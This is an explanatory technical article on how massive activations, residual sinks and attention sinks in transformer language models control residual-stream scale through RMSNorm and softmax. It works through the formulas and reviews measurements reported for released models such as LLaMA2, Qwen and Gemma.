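# Massive activations and attention sinks as controllers of residual-stream scale in language models

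## The residual stream, normalisation and three kinds of outlier

Transformer language models such as Llama and Qwen represent each token, or piece of text, as a list of numbers. Most of these numbers are of roughly similar size, but a few, called massive activations, are hundreds or thousands of times larger, often at the first token. That token also tends to be an attention sink, meaning that it draws a large share of the model's attention regardless of its meaning. Engineers first worried about massive activations because they make it hard to store a model's values at low precision. They also affect the numbers around them, because each layer divides its input by the input's overall size before using it, so one enormous number makes the others in the list smaller. A later idea is that training turned this side effect into a way of controlling scale, and the question here is whether it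 did.

### Tokens, blocks and the residual stream

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table gives each token a vector of $d$ numbers, with $d$ typically in the thousands. The model carries one such vector per token from the bottom of the network to the top, and this running vector is the residual stream. Its $d$ coordinates are its dimensions (some papers write "channels" or "features"), and the value of one dimension at one token is an activation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how every block of the network reads from the stream and adds its output back in.

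Blocks come in two types, which alternate. Attention blocks move information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks work on each token separately. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, take the Llama design as their reference because so many other open models follow it. There, block $i$ changes a token's vector $h_i$ as follows:

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i))$$

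$F_i$ is the attention or feed-forward computation, and RMSNorm is the division by size. In this pre-norm design, each block takes a normalised copy of the stream as input but adds its output to the unnormalised original. If one block adds a huge number, that number therefore stays in the stream at full size until a later block adds its negative.

The original transformer used post-norm, $h_{i+1} = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_i + F_i(h_i))$, which normalises the stream itself after each block. According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), pre-norm is now the standard because exploding gradients make post-norm training unstable. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) derives that the stream's expected scale stays constant across layers under post-norm and grows linearly with depth under pre-norm.

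In a pre-norm model, "scale" can refer to the size of the residual stream or the size of the normalised copy that a block reads. The stream can grow more or less freely, but the copy always has the same overall size before any learned weights act on it. An outlier makes the stream larger, which makes the other values in the copy smaller.

### What the normalisation step does

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, defined RMSNorm. For a vector $h$ with $d$ coordinates,

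$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)_j = g_j\,\frac{h_j}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} h_k^2}$$

The factor $g_j$ is the norm weight, a learned number for each dimension that starts at 1. The older LayerNorm subtracts the mean first and usually adds a learned shift at the end:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h)_j = g_j\,\frac{h_j - \mu}{\sigma} + b_j$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the coordinates of $h$. If the mean is zero, the two methods divide by the same quantity. Zhang and Sennrich dropped the mean on the hypothesis that LayerNorm works well because rescaling $h$, for example multiplying it by ten, does not change the output. RMSNorm keeps that property, and in their experiments it did about as well as LayerNorm and ran 7% to 64% faster.

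With all norm weights at 1, normalisation leaves the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged because its root-mean-square size is 1. If the last coordinate is 100 instead, the root-mean-square size rises to about 50, so the outlier comes out at 2 and the other three coordinates at 0.02. A small norm weight can reduce the outlier further, but the other three coordinates have already lost 98% of their size. The relevant measure of an outlier is therefore its norm share, $r = |h_j| / \lVert h \rVert$, the absolute value of the coordinate divided by the Euclidean length of the whole vector. Raw size is not enough, because a value of 100 dominates a vector whose Euclidean length is not much greater than 100 but hardly matters in one whose length is far greater.

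The effect depends on normalisation dividing every coordinate by the same number. Dynamic Tanh (DyT), a replacement for normalisation, computes $\gamma \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$ on each coordinate separately, so a large coordinate cannot shrink another. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, use DyT as a comparison to test whether outliers work through normalisation.

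### Attention and feed-forward blocks

An attention block contains several heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies the normalised vector of every token by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value. The query of the current token determines which tokens the head will draw on. The key of a token determines how well it matches a given query. The value of a token is the content it contributes if it does match. For token $i$, the head computes

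$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The left-hand formula is a softmax. It makes the attention weights $a_{ij}$ positive and forces them to sum to one. The sums stop at $i$ because a token has no access to the tokens after it. The first token is thus available to every later one, and can itself attend only to itself. A final matrix maps the joined outputs of all heads back to $d$ dimensions, and the block adds the result to the stream.

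The usual feed-forward block, SwiGLU, makes two different projections of the normalised vector into a wider space, passes one through a smooth nonlinearity, multiplies the two coordinate by coordinate, and projects the product back down. Because it multiplies two functions of the same input, a single block can turn a moderate input into an extreme output. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trace most massive activations to a few early blocks of this type.

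### Three kinds of outlier

A massive activation is a single very large value in one token's stream vector. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. Their definition, which they call loose, requires an absolute value above 100 that is also at least about 1,000 times the median of the hidden state (the stream vectors of all tokens at a given layer). In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 activations that a short sentence produces at one layer meet this definition. They always occur in the same two dimensions, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

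A residual sink is a fixed dimension whose activation is persistently large at most tokens. Qiu and colleagues, who coined the name, give no numerical threshold. They average the absolute activation of each dimension over all tokens, layers and inputs, then sort the dimensions by that average and plot them. The sinks appear in the plot as dark vertical stripes. A residual sink can have activations well below 100 and still be much larger than the other dimensions.

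The outlier feature is related to the residual sink, but the concept is older and more exactly defined. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) counts a dimension as an outlier if it reaches a magnitude of at least 6.0 in at least 25% of layers and at 6% or more of token positions. Dettmers and colleagues wanted to run large models in 8-bit arithmetic, and found that doing so no longer reduced accuracy once they kept every feature of magnitude 6 or more in 16 bits. They chose the other two thresholds so that their smallest model, with 125 million parameters, would have a single outlier. A dimension that is large at 7% of positions can therefore be an outlier feature without being a residual sink in any useful sense.

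The studies also measure activations in different places. Sun, Chen and colleagues measure the residual stream itself. Dettmers and colleagues measure the inputs to the attention projections and the first feed-forward layer, and in a pre-norm model most of these inputs are the normalised copy of the stream, after multiplication by the norm weights. A dimension that is huge in the stream but has a tiny norm weight could therefore fail the test Dettmers and colleagues use.

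An attention sink is a pattern of attention, not a large value in the residual stream, in which one token, usually the first, receives a large share of the weights $a_{ij}$ regardless of its meaning. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found this pattern while trying to save memory, and described it in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. When Llama-2-13B kept only the latest 1,024 tokens of a long book, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens plus the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. Replacing the original first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so position matters far more than content. They explain sinks by the softmax, which makes the weights sum to one. Even when no token is relevant to a head, its weight must go somewhere, and the opening tokens are the ones that every later token can attend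 to. Researchers measure how common sinks are in a model by the sink ratio, the share of heads whose average attention to the sink token exceeds some threshold.

Authors use these names inconsistently, and the same object may be called an outlier neuron, a rogue dimension, a spike or a sink. Sun, Chen and colleagues applied the 2022 criterion to LLaMA2-7B and 13B, also requiring a feature to meet it on more than 90 of 100 text sequences. They found 10 and 25 outlier features respectively, none of them in a dimension that holds massive activations. But the categories can overlap. Qiu and colleagues report that in Qwen3-235B-A22B, dimension 1423 carries a massive activation at the first token and is a residual sink at most others, so the dimension alone is not enough to identify which phenomenon a paper has measured.

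### Three routes, and two meanings of control

There are three separate ways in which an outlier could control scale:

- At a token that carries a massive activation, RMSNorm divides by a size that the outlier dominates, so the rest of that one token's vector shrinks.
- At every token where a residual sink is large, the same division shrinks the other dimensions of that token's vector.
- In an attention head, a sink token takes up part of the softmax weight, and if its value vector is small, the head's output shrinks.

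In the third route, the softmax does the normalising instead of RMSNorm. The routes get confused partly because massive activations often help to produce the sink. But if removing attention sinks makes attention outputs badly scaled, that gives no evidence about the second route. A measurement at the first token also gives little evidence about the thousands of other tokens.

Under RMSNorm, any large coordinate shrinks the others, so showing that an outlier does this tells us little about its role. It is more informative to test whether the amount of shrinkage depends on the input. Fixed rescaling shrinks the other coordinates by the same factor every time. The norm weight or the next matrix could do the same, so an outlier with only this effect acts as a constant parameter. Gating shrinks the other coordinates by a factor that depends on the input, which a constant parameter cannot reproduce.

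RMSNorm scales the other dimensions by a factor of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, relative to the same vector normalised without the outlier. If a residual sink has a norm share of 0.9 at every token, the other dimensions are always scaled to 44% of that baseline, which is fixed rescaling. If its share is 0.5 at some tokens and 0.95 at others, they are scaled to 87% and 31%, which is gating, whether or not the model benefits from the variation. The factor can also vary when the outlier is constant, because $r$ falls as the rest of the vector grows.

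If an attention sink has a value vector close to zero and receives weight $a$, the head's output is approximately $1-a$ times the weighted average of the other tokens' values. Since $a$ depends on the query, this factor can differ from token to token, which makes gating easier to achieve than with a residual sink.

### How the idea developed

The first reports concerned BERT, a post-norm model that fills in masked words. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) describes "outlier neurons" in BERT and its relative RoBERTa, and traces them to position embeddings and LayerNorm. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, showed that disabling a few "outlier dimensions", fewer than 0.0001% of BERT's weights, badly damages the model, and found a similar effect in GPT-2. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, used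 the term "rogue dimensions" and found one in XLNet that accounts for over 99% of the expected cosine similarity between random tokens in two of the model's layers. They also found that the dimensions that dominate similarity are not the ones that dominate the model's predictions, so a dimension's size alone does not establish its importance.

These discoveries don't map clearly onto the later categories. Qiu and colleagues hold that the BERT outliers largely correspond to massive activations. But Kovaleva and colleagues found abnormal values in their outlier dimensions at up to 95% of tokens, which looks more like a residual sink. The large values also arise differently. In BERT, LayerNorm produces them through its learned weights and shifts, whereas in a pre-norm model they build up in the residual stream before normalisation.

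Reports of outlier features followed in 2022, of attention sinks in 2023 and of massive activations in 2024. By then, Sun, Chen and colleagues had proposed a function for massive activations, though not one related to scale. They argued that these activations act as fixed bias terms, which the model depends on and which hardly vary with the input.

In 2026, Qiu and colleagues proposed a general account of outliers, which they named outlier-driven rescaling. In this account, attention sinks act through softmax and residual sinks through RMSNorm, and both serve to adjust the size of everything that is not an outlier. They credit earlier versions of the idea to Karras and colleagues (2020), who found outliers scaling signals through normalisation in the image generator StyleGAN, and to Bondarenko and colleagues (2023) and An and colleagues (2025), who treated attention outliers as scaling factors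 that depend on context. Their title calls the rescaling essential for training, but they leave open why a network should need it. The same year, Sun, Canziani and colleagues concluded that a model can do without massive activations, or without attention sinks, and predict text no worse. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Sun, Canziani and colleagues did not set out to remove residual sinks.

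## What the mathematics of normalisation allows

Qiu and colleagues disagree with Sun, Canziani and colleagues about how much a model needs its outliers, but both accounts rest on the same arithmetic. Exact formulas describe how outliers act through RMSNorm and softmax. When realistic numbers are used in these formulas, an outlier affects scale very strongly in some places and has almost no effect in others.

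### How one coordinate shrinks the others

Take a stream vector $h$ with $d$ coordinates, in which coordinate $j$ has norm share $r$. The other coordinates (the background) then have a combined squared length of $(1-r^2)\lVert h\rVert^2$. With every norm weight at 1, RMSNorm turns a background coordinate $h_k$ into $\sqrt{d}\,h_k/\lVert h\rVert$. If coordinate $j$ were zero, the vector would be shorter, and the result would be $\sqrt{d}\,h_k/(\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\lVert h\rVert)$. The ratio of the two is

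$$\frac{\sqrt{d}\,h_k/\lVert h\rVert}{\sqrt{d}\,h_k/(\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\lVert h\rVert)} = \sqrt{1-r^2}$$

This factor is the same for every background coordinate, so their proportions to one another do not change. It does not depend on the norm weights, because $g_k$ multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. If a vector has several outliers, $r^2$ becomes the sum of their squared norm shares.

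LayerNorm has the same effect, and an outlier also shifts the mean. A single value of 2,000 among 4,096 coordinates raises the mean by about 0.5, and LayerNorm subtracts that amount from every coordinate before dividing by the standard deviation.

For a single outlier of size $m$ and a background with root-mean-square size $s$, the factor becomes

$$\sqrt{1-r^2} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{m^2}{(d-1)\,s^2}}}$$

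The outlier therefore begins to matter when it approaches $\sqrt{d}$ times the background's size, which is 64 times in a vector with 4,096 coordinates. An outlier ten times the background's size would stand out on a plot, but it shrinks the other coordinates by only about 1%. At 64 times, it scales them by 0.71. Well beyond that point, each doubling of the outlier roughly halves the other coordinates.

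Massive activations are far past this point. The usual criterion requires a magnitude about 1,000 times the median. If the background follows a bell curve, that is about 670 times its root-mean-square size, and with 4,096 coordinates the shrinkage factor is below 0.1. Residual sinks have no agreed threshold, so calling something a residual sink doesn't imply any particular amount of shrinkage.

### A token that carries massive activations

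Sun, Chen and colleagues averaged the largest activations of LLaMA2-7B over 100 text sequences. The top two had means of 2,556.8 and −1,507.0, against a median of about 0.2. The model's vectors have 4,096 coordinates, so these two values alone give the first token a root-mean-square size of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2557^2 + 1507^2}{4096}} \approx 46$$

RMSNorm divides by this number, so an ordinary value of 0.2 becomes about 0.004. Without the two outliers, the result would depend on the size of the background. If the background had a root-mean-square size of 0.3, the 0.2 would become about 0.67, so the outliers shrink it roughly 150-fold.

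The figure of 0.3 is a guess based on the median, and the comparison is sensitive to it. Sun, Chen and colleagues also list a fifth-largest value of 157 in a short example sentence, which is too small to count as massive. If a value of that size were at the first token, it alone would raise the background's size to about 2.5. An ordinary value of 0.2 would then be normalised to 0.08 without the massive activations, and they would account for closer to a 20-fold reduction. The 0.004 is much more certain, because the two largest values almost completely determine the divisor.

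After normalisation, the massive activations are about 55 and −33. Sun, Canziani and colleagues prove that, before any norm weight is applied, no normalised coordinate can exceed $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 here. So the block receives a vector with two moderately large entries and 4,094 entries close to zero. They describe this vector as sparse and nearly constant, since the outlier dimensions keep almost the same ratio to each other at every token with massive activations.

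The example sentence illustrates the near-constancy. Its four largest values have magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. LLaMA2-7B has two massive activations per carrier token, so the larger pair presumably belongs to the first token and the smaller pair to the full stop. The larger pair is more than three times the size of the smaller, but RMSNorm turns them into magnitudes of 55.1 and 32.5 at one token and 55.0 and 32.7 at the other, so the next block receives almost identical inputs from the two tokens.

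This shrinkage is extreme but not very adjustable. The two massive activations have standard deviations of 141 and 83, each about 5.5% of its mean. If the two rise and fall together, the divisor also varies by about 5.5%, and an ordinary activation of 0.2 is scaled to between 0.0041 and 0.0046 for most inputs. In LLaMA2-13B, the corresponding variation is about 1%.

### A residual sink at an ordinary token

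The outliers are much smaller at ordinary tokens. The largest activation that Qiu and colleagues found anywhere in the residual stream of Qwen3-Next is 38.5, and the models they trained themselves have 2,048 dimensions. Combining these figures gives an illustrative residual sink, though not a measurement of any one model. If the other coordinates have a root-mean-square size of 1, a coordinate of 38.5 causes normalisation to shrink them to 0.76 of what they would otherwise be. Doubling that coordinate to 77 lowers the fraction to 0.51.

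The size of the background matters as much as the size of the sink:

| Background size (root mean square) | Factor with a sink of 38.5 | Factor with a sink of 77 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The residual stream of a pre-norm model tends to grow with depth, so a sink fixed at 38.5 would shrink the background strongly in early layers and hardly at all in late ones. The sink would have to grow with the rest of the stream to keep the shrinkage factor steady.

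The effect on a block's output can be greater than the effect on its input. Suppose the sink dimension contributes little to the block's projections, and the sink multiplies everything else by a factor $c < 1$. Attention scores are products of a query and a key, so if both tokens have the same factor, the scores are multiplied by $c^2$ and the attention weights become more even. SwiGLU also multiplies two projections of its input, after applying a smooth function to one of them. That function returns about half its input near zero and about its full input for large positive values, so in both ranges the block's output is multiplied by roughly $c^2$. An input factor of 0.76 then gives an output factor of about 0.58, and 0.51 gives about 0.26.

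A block can therefore use a residual sink to change scale by adding just one number in one dimension. Until some block cancels that number, it shrinks the other 2,047 dimensions of every later block's normalised input. It can't shrink them selectively, because the same factor applies to all of them. That factor also applies to the inputs to an attention block's queries, keys and values, which share one normalised vector.

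### The size of the whole normalised vector

Qiu and colleagues prove a related result about the normalised vector as a whole, outlier included. They assume one outlier dimension $j$ with a small norm weight, $|g_j| \le \varepsilon \lVert g\rVert_\infty$, where $\lVert g\rVert_\infty$ is the largest norm weight in absolute value. Then

$$\lVert \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)\rVert_{\text{rms}} \le \lVert g\rVert_\infty \sqrt{(1-r^2) + \varepsilon^2 r^2}$$

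The proof takes only a few lines. Let $u = h/\lVert h\rVert$, a vector of Euclidean length 1. Its squared outlier coordinate is $r^2$, and its other squares sum to $1-r^2$. The root-mean-square size of the normalised vector is the length of $u$ after each coordinate has met its norm weight, so its square is

$$g_j^2 r^2 + \sum_{k\neq j} g_k^2 u_k^2$$

The outlier's term is at most $\varepsilon^2\lVert g\rVert_\infty^2 r^2$ and the sum is at most $\lVert g\rVert_\infty^2(1-r^2)$. Adding these and taking the square root gives the bound.

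The published proof contains a small error in the definition of $u$. Qiu and colleagues divide $h$ by its root-mean-square size, which gives a vector whose squared entries sum to $d$, but they then use $r^2$ and $1-r^2$, which are correct only for a vector of unit Euclidean length. The bound still holds if $h$ is divided by its Euclidean length instead.

The factor $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ does not depend on the outlier's norm weight, but reducing the total output requires that weight to be small. When all norm weights are 1, RMSNorm always returns a vector of root-mean-square size 1. An outlier can then shrink the background only by increasing its own share of the output, and the bound with $\varepsilon = 1$ no longer depends on $r$. With a norm share of 0.9 and all other weights at 1, a norm weight of 0.5 on the outlier dimension gives a bound of 0.63. A weight of 0.006, similar to those Qiu and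 colleagues observed in such dimensions, gives 0.44.

The upper limit can fall without the actual size falling, so the exact expression is needed. Let $A$ be the root-mean-square norm weight of the background, counting each coordinate in proportion to its squared size. The squared size of the normalised vector is then $A^2(1-r^2) + g_j^2r^2$. If the outlier grows while the background keeps its proportions, the squared size falls when $|g_j| < A$ and rises when $|g_j| > A$. For the size to fall, the outlier dimension's weight therefore doesn't have to be extremely small, only smaller than the typical weight of the background.

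Sun, Canziani and colleagues leave norm weights out of their formulas because the matrix that follows can absorb them. Small entries in that matrix would mute an outlier just as a small norm weight would, and large entries could undo a small norm weight. An ordinary norm weight is therefore weak evidence that a block uses the outlier's own value.

### Why a large vector hardly turns

RMSNorm discards a vector's length, so the input to a block changes from layer to layer only as much as the residual-stream vector $h$ changes direction. If a block adds an update $\delta$ at right angles to $h$, the vector turns by $\arctan(\lVert\delta\rVert/\lVert h\rVert)$.

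The first token's vector in the LLaMA2-7B example has a length of about 2,968, so an update of length 20 turns it by about 0.4 degrees. An ordinary token's vector whose 4,096 coordinates have a root-mean-square size of 0.3 has a length of about 19, and the same update turns it by 46 degrees.

Even many updates together would barely turn the vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, block 4 creates the massive activations and block 62 removes them, with 57 blocks in between. If each of these 57 blocks added an update of length 20, all at right angles to one another and to the original vector, together they would turn it by only about 3 degrees. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also report that the intermediate blocks' updates in the outlier dimensions are typically two to three orders of magnitude smaller than the massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026)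 reports measurements that fit this calculation. Massive activations emerge abruptly in a single layer, and the tokens that carry them have a stable direction from then on.

The outlier does not delete the token's other content. An update of length 20 is longer than the whole background in the example, so a single block can rewrite that background almost completely while the normalised copy barely changes. Once a late block cancels the outlier, the background returns to a normal size in the normalised copy, including everything the intermediate blocks wrote into it.

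A moderate residual sink stabilises the vector's direction much less. In the illustrative model with 2,048 dimensions, an update of length 20 turns the vector by 24 degrees without a sink and by 19 degrees with a sink of 38.5.

Dividing by a large length also shrinks the gradients passing back through RMSNorm. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen and Yao, 2026) looks to backpropagation for the link between sinks and massive activations.

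### The same effect in softmax

Suppose that in some attention head, token $i$ gives the sink a weight of $a$, and that the sink has value vector $v_s$. If the head had no access to the sink, the other weights would keep their proportions, but each would be larger by a factor of $1/(1-a)$ so that they still summed to 1. Writing $\bar{o}_i$ for the output that the head would produce in that case,

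$$o_i = a\,v_s + (1-a)\,\bar{o}_i$$

This identity is exact. If $v_s$ is close to zero, only the second term is left, so the sink multiplies the head's output by $1-a$.

The factor depends on the attention scores (the scaled products of queries and keys, before the softmax). Let $z_s$ be the sink's score, and $Z$ the sum of the exponentials of all other scores. Then

$$1-a = \frac{Z}{Z + e^{z_s}}$$

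If a head attends to a sink with a score of 9.1 and 1,000 other tokens with scores of 0, the sink receives 90% of the weight and the head's output is a tenth of its usual size. If one of the 1,000 tokens then matches the query and its score rises to 10, the sink's weight falls to 28% and the factor scaling the output rises from 0.10 to 0.72. A head with a constant sink can thus produce little output until a token matches the query.

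This works well only if the sink's value vector is small, which measurements broadly support. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that in LLaMA3-8B Base the first token has by far the longest stream vector, but unusually short key and value vectors. RMSNorm explains how both can be true. After normalisation, a carrier token has only a few sizeable coordinates, so its value vector is approximately a combination of the few corresponding columns of the value matrix. If those columns or the norm weights in those dimensions are small, the value vector is small, however large the raw activation was.

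The sink's value vector is small but not zero. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports median ratios between 0.05 and 0.30 across models for its length relative to a typical value vector in the same head. If the ratio is 0.2 and $\bar{o}_i$ is as long as a typical value vector, with that length taken as 1, then at $a = 0.5$ the sink contributes a vector of length 0.1 and the other tokens contribute one of length 0.5, so $1-a$ is a fair approximation. At $a = 0.9$, the sink contributes 0.18 and the other tokens 0.10. The approximation is therefore worst in the heads that a sink suppresses most.

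The direction of the leftover term also matters. According to *Contribution Weights* (2026), the value vectors of sinks systematically point away from those of meaningful tokens, so their direction suppresses information as well as their small size. In the extreme case, where a value vector of relative length 0.2 points exactly opposite to $\bar{o}_i$, the factor is $1-1.2a$ instead of $1-a$. At $a = 0.7$ that is 0.16 instead of 0.30, and at $a \approx 0.83$ the output vanishes. The simple identity can therefore understate how strongly a sink suppresses a head.

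### Sinks and the mixing of tokens

According to one theory, the purpose of scaling down a head's output may be to prevent tokens from mixing too much. Attention moves information between tokens by averaging, and repeated averaging over dozens of layers can make the tokens' vectors so similar that their differences become hard to recover.

A sink would help by reducing the influence of one token on another. If the value vector of token $j$ changes while the attention weights stay fixed, the head's output at token $i$ changes by $a_{ij}$ times as much. By the softmax identity, the multiplier would be $a_{ij}/(1-a)$ without the sink, so the sink multiplies this direct influence by $1-a$. Influence that passes through $k$ attention blocks is multiplied by $(1-a)^k$ if the sink receives the same weight in each. With $a = 0.8$, three blocks leave less than 1% of the influence there would be without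 the sink. Deeper models have more opportunities to mix tokens, and longer contexts supply more tokens to mix, so on this theory both depth and context length should affect how much a model relies on sinks.

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) extends the theory to massive activations. In its account, attention sinks suppress mixing among ordinary tokens, and massive activations suppress mixing between the sink token and the ordinary ones. The second kind of suppression is needed because a token that receives 90% of the attention would spread its content across the entire text if its value vector carried any.

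The arithmetic of RMSNorm suggests how a massive activation could prevent such mixing in both directions. It shrinks the sink token's particular content to almost nothing before the value matrix reads it, so what other tokens receive is small and nearly the same for every input. And because a very long vector hardly turns, whatever the sink token takes in from other tokens barely changes its normalised copy. (The first token has nothing to take in, since it can attend only to itself, but a full stop in the middle of a text does.)

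In the same paper, removing the sink token's value vector can bring attention sinks back even when massive activations are absent, which fits this division of labour. If the massive activation keeps the sink's content out of other tokens, it is unnecessary when the sink has no value vector. On this reading, the extreme shrinkage at the carrier token makes the sink harmless, and a change of scale affects ordinary tokens only through softmax.

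The paper also argues that gates and added normalisation layers can remove massive activations while largely preserving sinks. But when Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with input-dependent gates, both the massive activations and the sinks nearly disappeared.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs are Two Sides of the Same Coin* places limited mixing within a wider theory, Mix-Compress-Refine. According to this theory, a model mixes tokens broadly in its early layers, computes with little mixing in the middle ones, and refines selected information in the late ones. In models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters, the paper finds that sinks and "compression valleys" both appear at the same time as the first token develops an extreme norm. Compression valleys are stretches of middle layers in which the token vectors, taken together, vary along only a few directions.

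The link between compression and the extreme norm may be less informative than it sounds, because one long vector can dominate a measure of compression. If the first token's vector has length 2,968 and 999 others have length 19 each, the first accounts for 96% of the total squared length. The whole set then looks compressed, even if the other 999 vectors are as varied as before.

### Limits of the algebra

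RMSNorm normalises each token separately, so the first token's activation of 2,557 is not part of any other token's sum of squares and cannot directly shrink other tokens. A carrier can affect other tokens only through attention, where the relevant factor is $1-a$. The 150-fold shrinkage at the first token does not affect that factor.

A constant parameter could do everything that a constant outlier does at the token that carries it. Implementations of RMSNorm usually add a tiny number to the mean of the squares to avoid division by zero. An outlier of constant size $m$ adds $m^2/d$ to the same mean, which has the same effect on the background as increasing that number by $m^2/d$. For a value of 38.5 in 2,048 dimensions, the increase is about 0.72.

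If the background has a steady size of 1, the result is a fixed rescaling by 0.76, which the next matrix could cancel by being 1.31 times larger. If the background's size varies, the factor varies too, as the table above shows, and larger backgrounds are still larger after normalisation. A constant of 0.72 inside RMSNorm would produce exactly the same dependence on the input. A residual sink can perform gating that no constant could reproduce only if its own value changes with the input.

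Even if a sink does change, it might do so for unrelated reasons, because the factor $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ applies equally to an untrained network with a random spike added.

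## Measurements in released models

Researchers have measured outliers in a few dozen released models. They know a good deal about how large massive activations are, which tokens carry them and which weights write them. They know much less about residual sinks, which could matter more for scale because they affect nearly every token.

### Sizes and positions

Sun, Chen and colleagues give detailed figures for three models. They measured the sizes below on short sentences and the positions on 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens. The last column is the median value divided by the root-mean-square size the first token's vector would have if all but its two largest values were zero.

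| Model | Two largest values | Median | Dimensions | Carrier tokens | Median value after RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 and 1,547 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | First token, first full stop or line break | 0.004 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 and 781 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | First token only | 0.02 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 and 5,296 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | First token, delimiters, some words such as "and" and "of" | 0.002 |

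The massive activations of Mixtral-8x7B are more than five times as large as those of LLaMA2-13B, but the difference has little effect on the next block, because normalisation reduces ordinary values at the carrier token to almost zero in both models. Larger models do not always have larger massive activations. Those of LLaMA2-13B are smaller than those of LLaMA2-7B, while those of LLaMA2-70B exceed 15,000.

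MPT and GPT-2 have massive activations only at the first token, like LLaMA2-13B. LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2 resemble Mixtral-8x7B, which also has them at delimiters and at words with little meaning. In long sequences, Mixtral's additional massive activations are mostly near the beginning.

Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that models use such tokens because overwriting them does little harm. This fits the arithmetic, since normalisation almost erases a carrier token's other content in every block until the outlier disappears. The erasure directly affects at most two tokens, or 0.05%, in a LLaMA2-7B sequence of 4,096 tokens.

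### A survey of 18 models

Sun, Chen and colleagues ran most of their tests without the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, a special marker that many models expect before the text. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) applied the same definition of massive activations to 18 models and found them in 17 models with the BOS token and in 14 without it.

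OLMo-2-7B was the only model with no massive activations in either condition. Its perplexity on WikiText, a standard test set, is 5.76 with the marker, against 5.13 for LLaMA-2-7B and 7.14 for the earlier OLMo-7B. Perplexities aren't strictly comparable between models that divide text into tokens differently, but OLMo-2-7B clearly works, so a released model can be competent without massive activations. Owen and colleagues did not examine whether it has residual sinks.

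The other three models that lost their massive activations without the marker were Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Removing the marker also damaged them badly. Gemma-7B's perplexity on WikiText rose from 6.40 to about 311 million, and Gemma-2-9B's rose from 6.38 to 123. This comparison can't establish whether losing the massive activations caused the damage or removing the marker caused both.

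Massive activations in the newer Gemma-3 models exceed the range of 16-bit floating-point numbers, which ends at about 65,500, so Owen and colleagues had to run these models in 32-bit arithmetic. They also found that words such as "polished", "mass" and "cold" can have massive activations in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Falcon-7B, so in some models, massive activations aren't limited to words with little meaning.

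In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) found that some tokens in Mistral-7B produce neither massive activations nor an attention sink, even in first position. The BOS marker produces both in that position, and adding it removed the massive activations from the first delimiter in the text.

### Rise, plateau and fall

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tracked the three largest activation magnitudes through each model and recorded what each block added to the residual stream. They number the blocks so that each layer has an odd-numbered attention block and an even-numbered feed-forward block. One or two early "step-up" blocks add the extreme values, which then stay roughly constant through most of the network. One or a few late "step-down" blocks add values of similar size and opposite sign.

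| Model | Number of blocks | Step-up blocks | Step-down blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

Every step-up block in the table is a feed-forward block, while attention blocks do some of the cancelling. Blocks 4 and 8 of the Llama 2 models are in layers 2 and 4, where Sun, Chen and colleagues first saw massive activations. In Llama 3 8B, the step-down block is the last block.

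It is unclear how one block can cancel outliers of different sizes. In the LLaMA2-7B example sentence, the largest value is 2,622 at one carrier and presumably 802 at the other, yet the normalised copies of the two tokens are almost identical. A block that receives nearly identical inputs will produce nearly identical outputs, so block 62 would have to respond to the small remaining differences in the background to cancel both outliers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues do not discuss this case.

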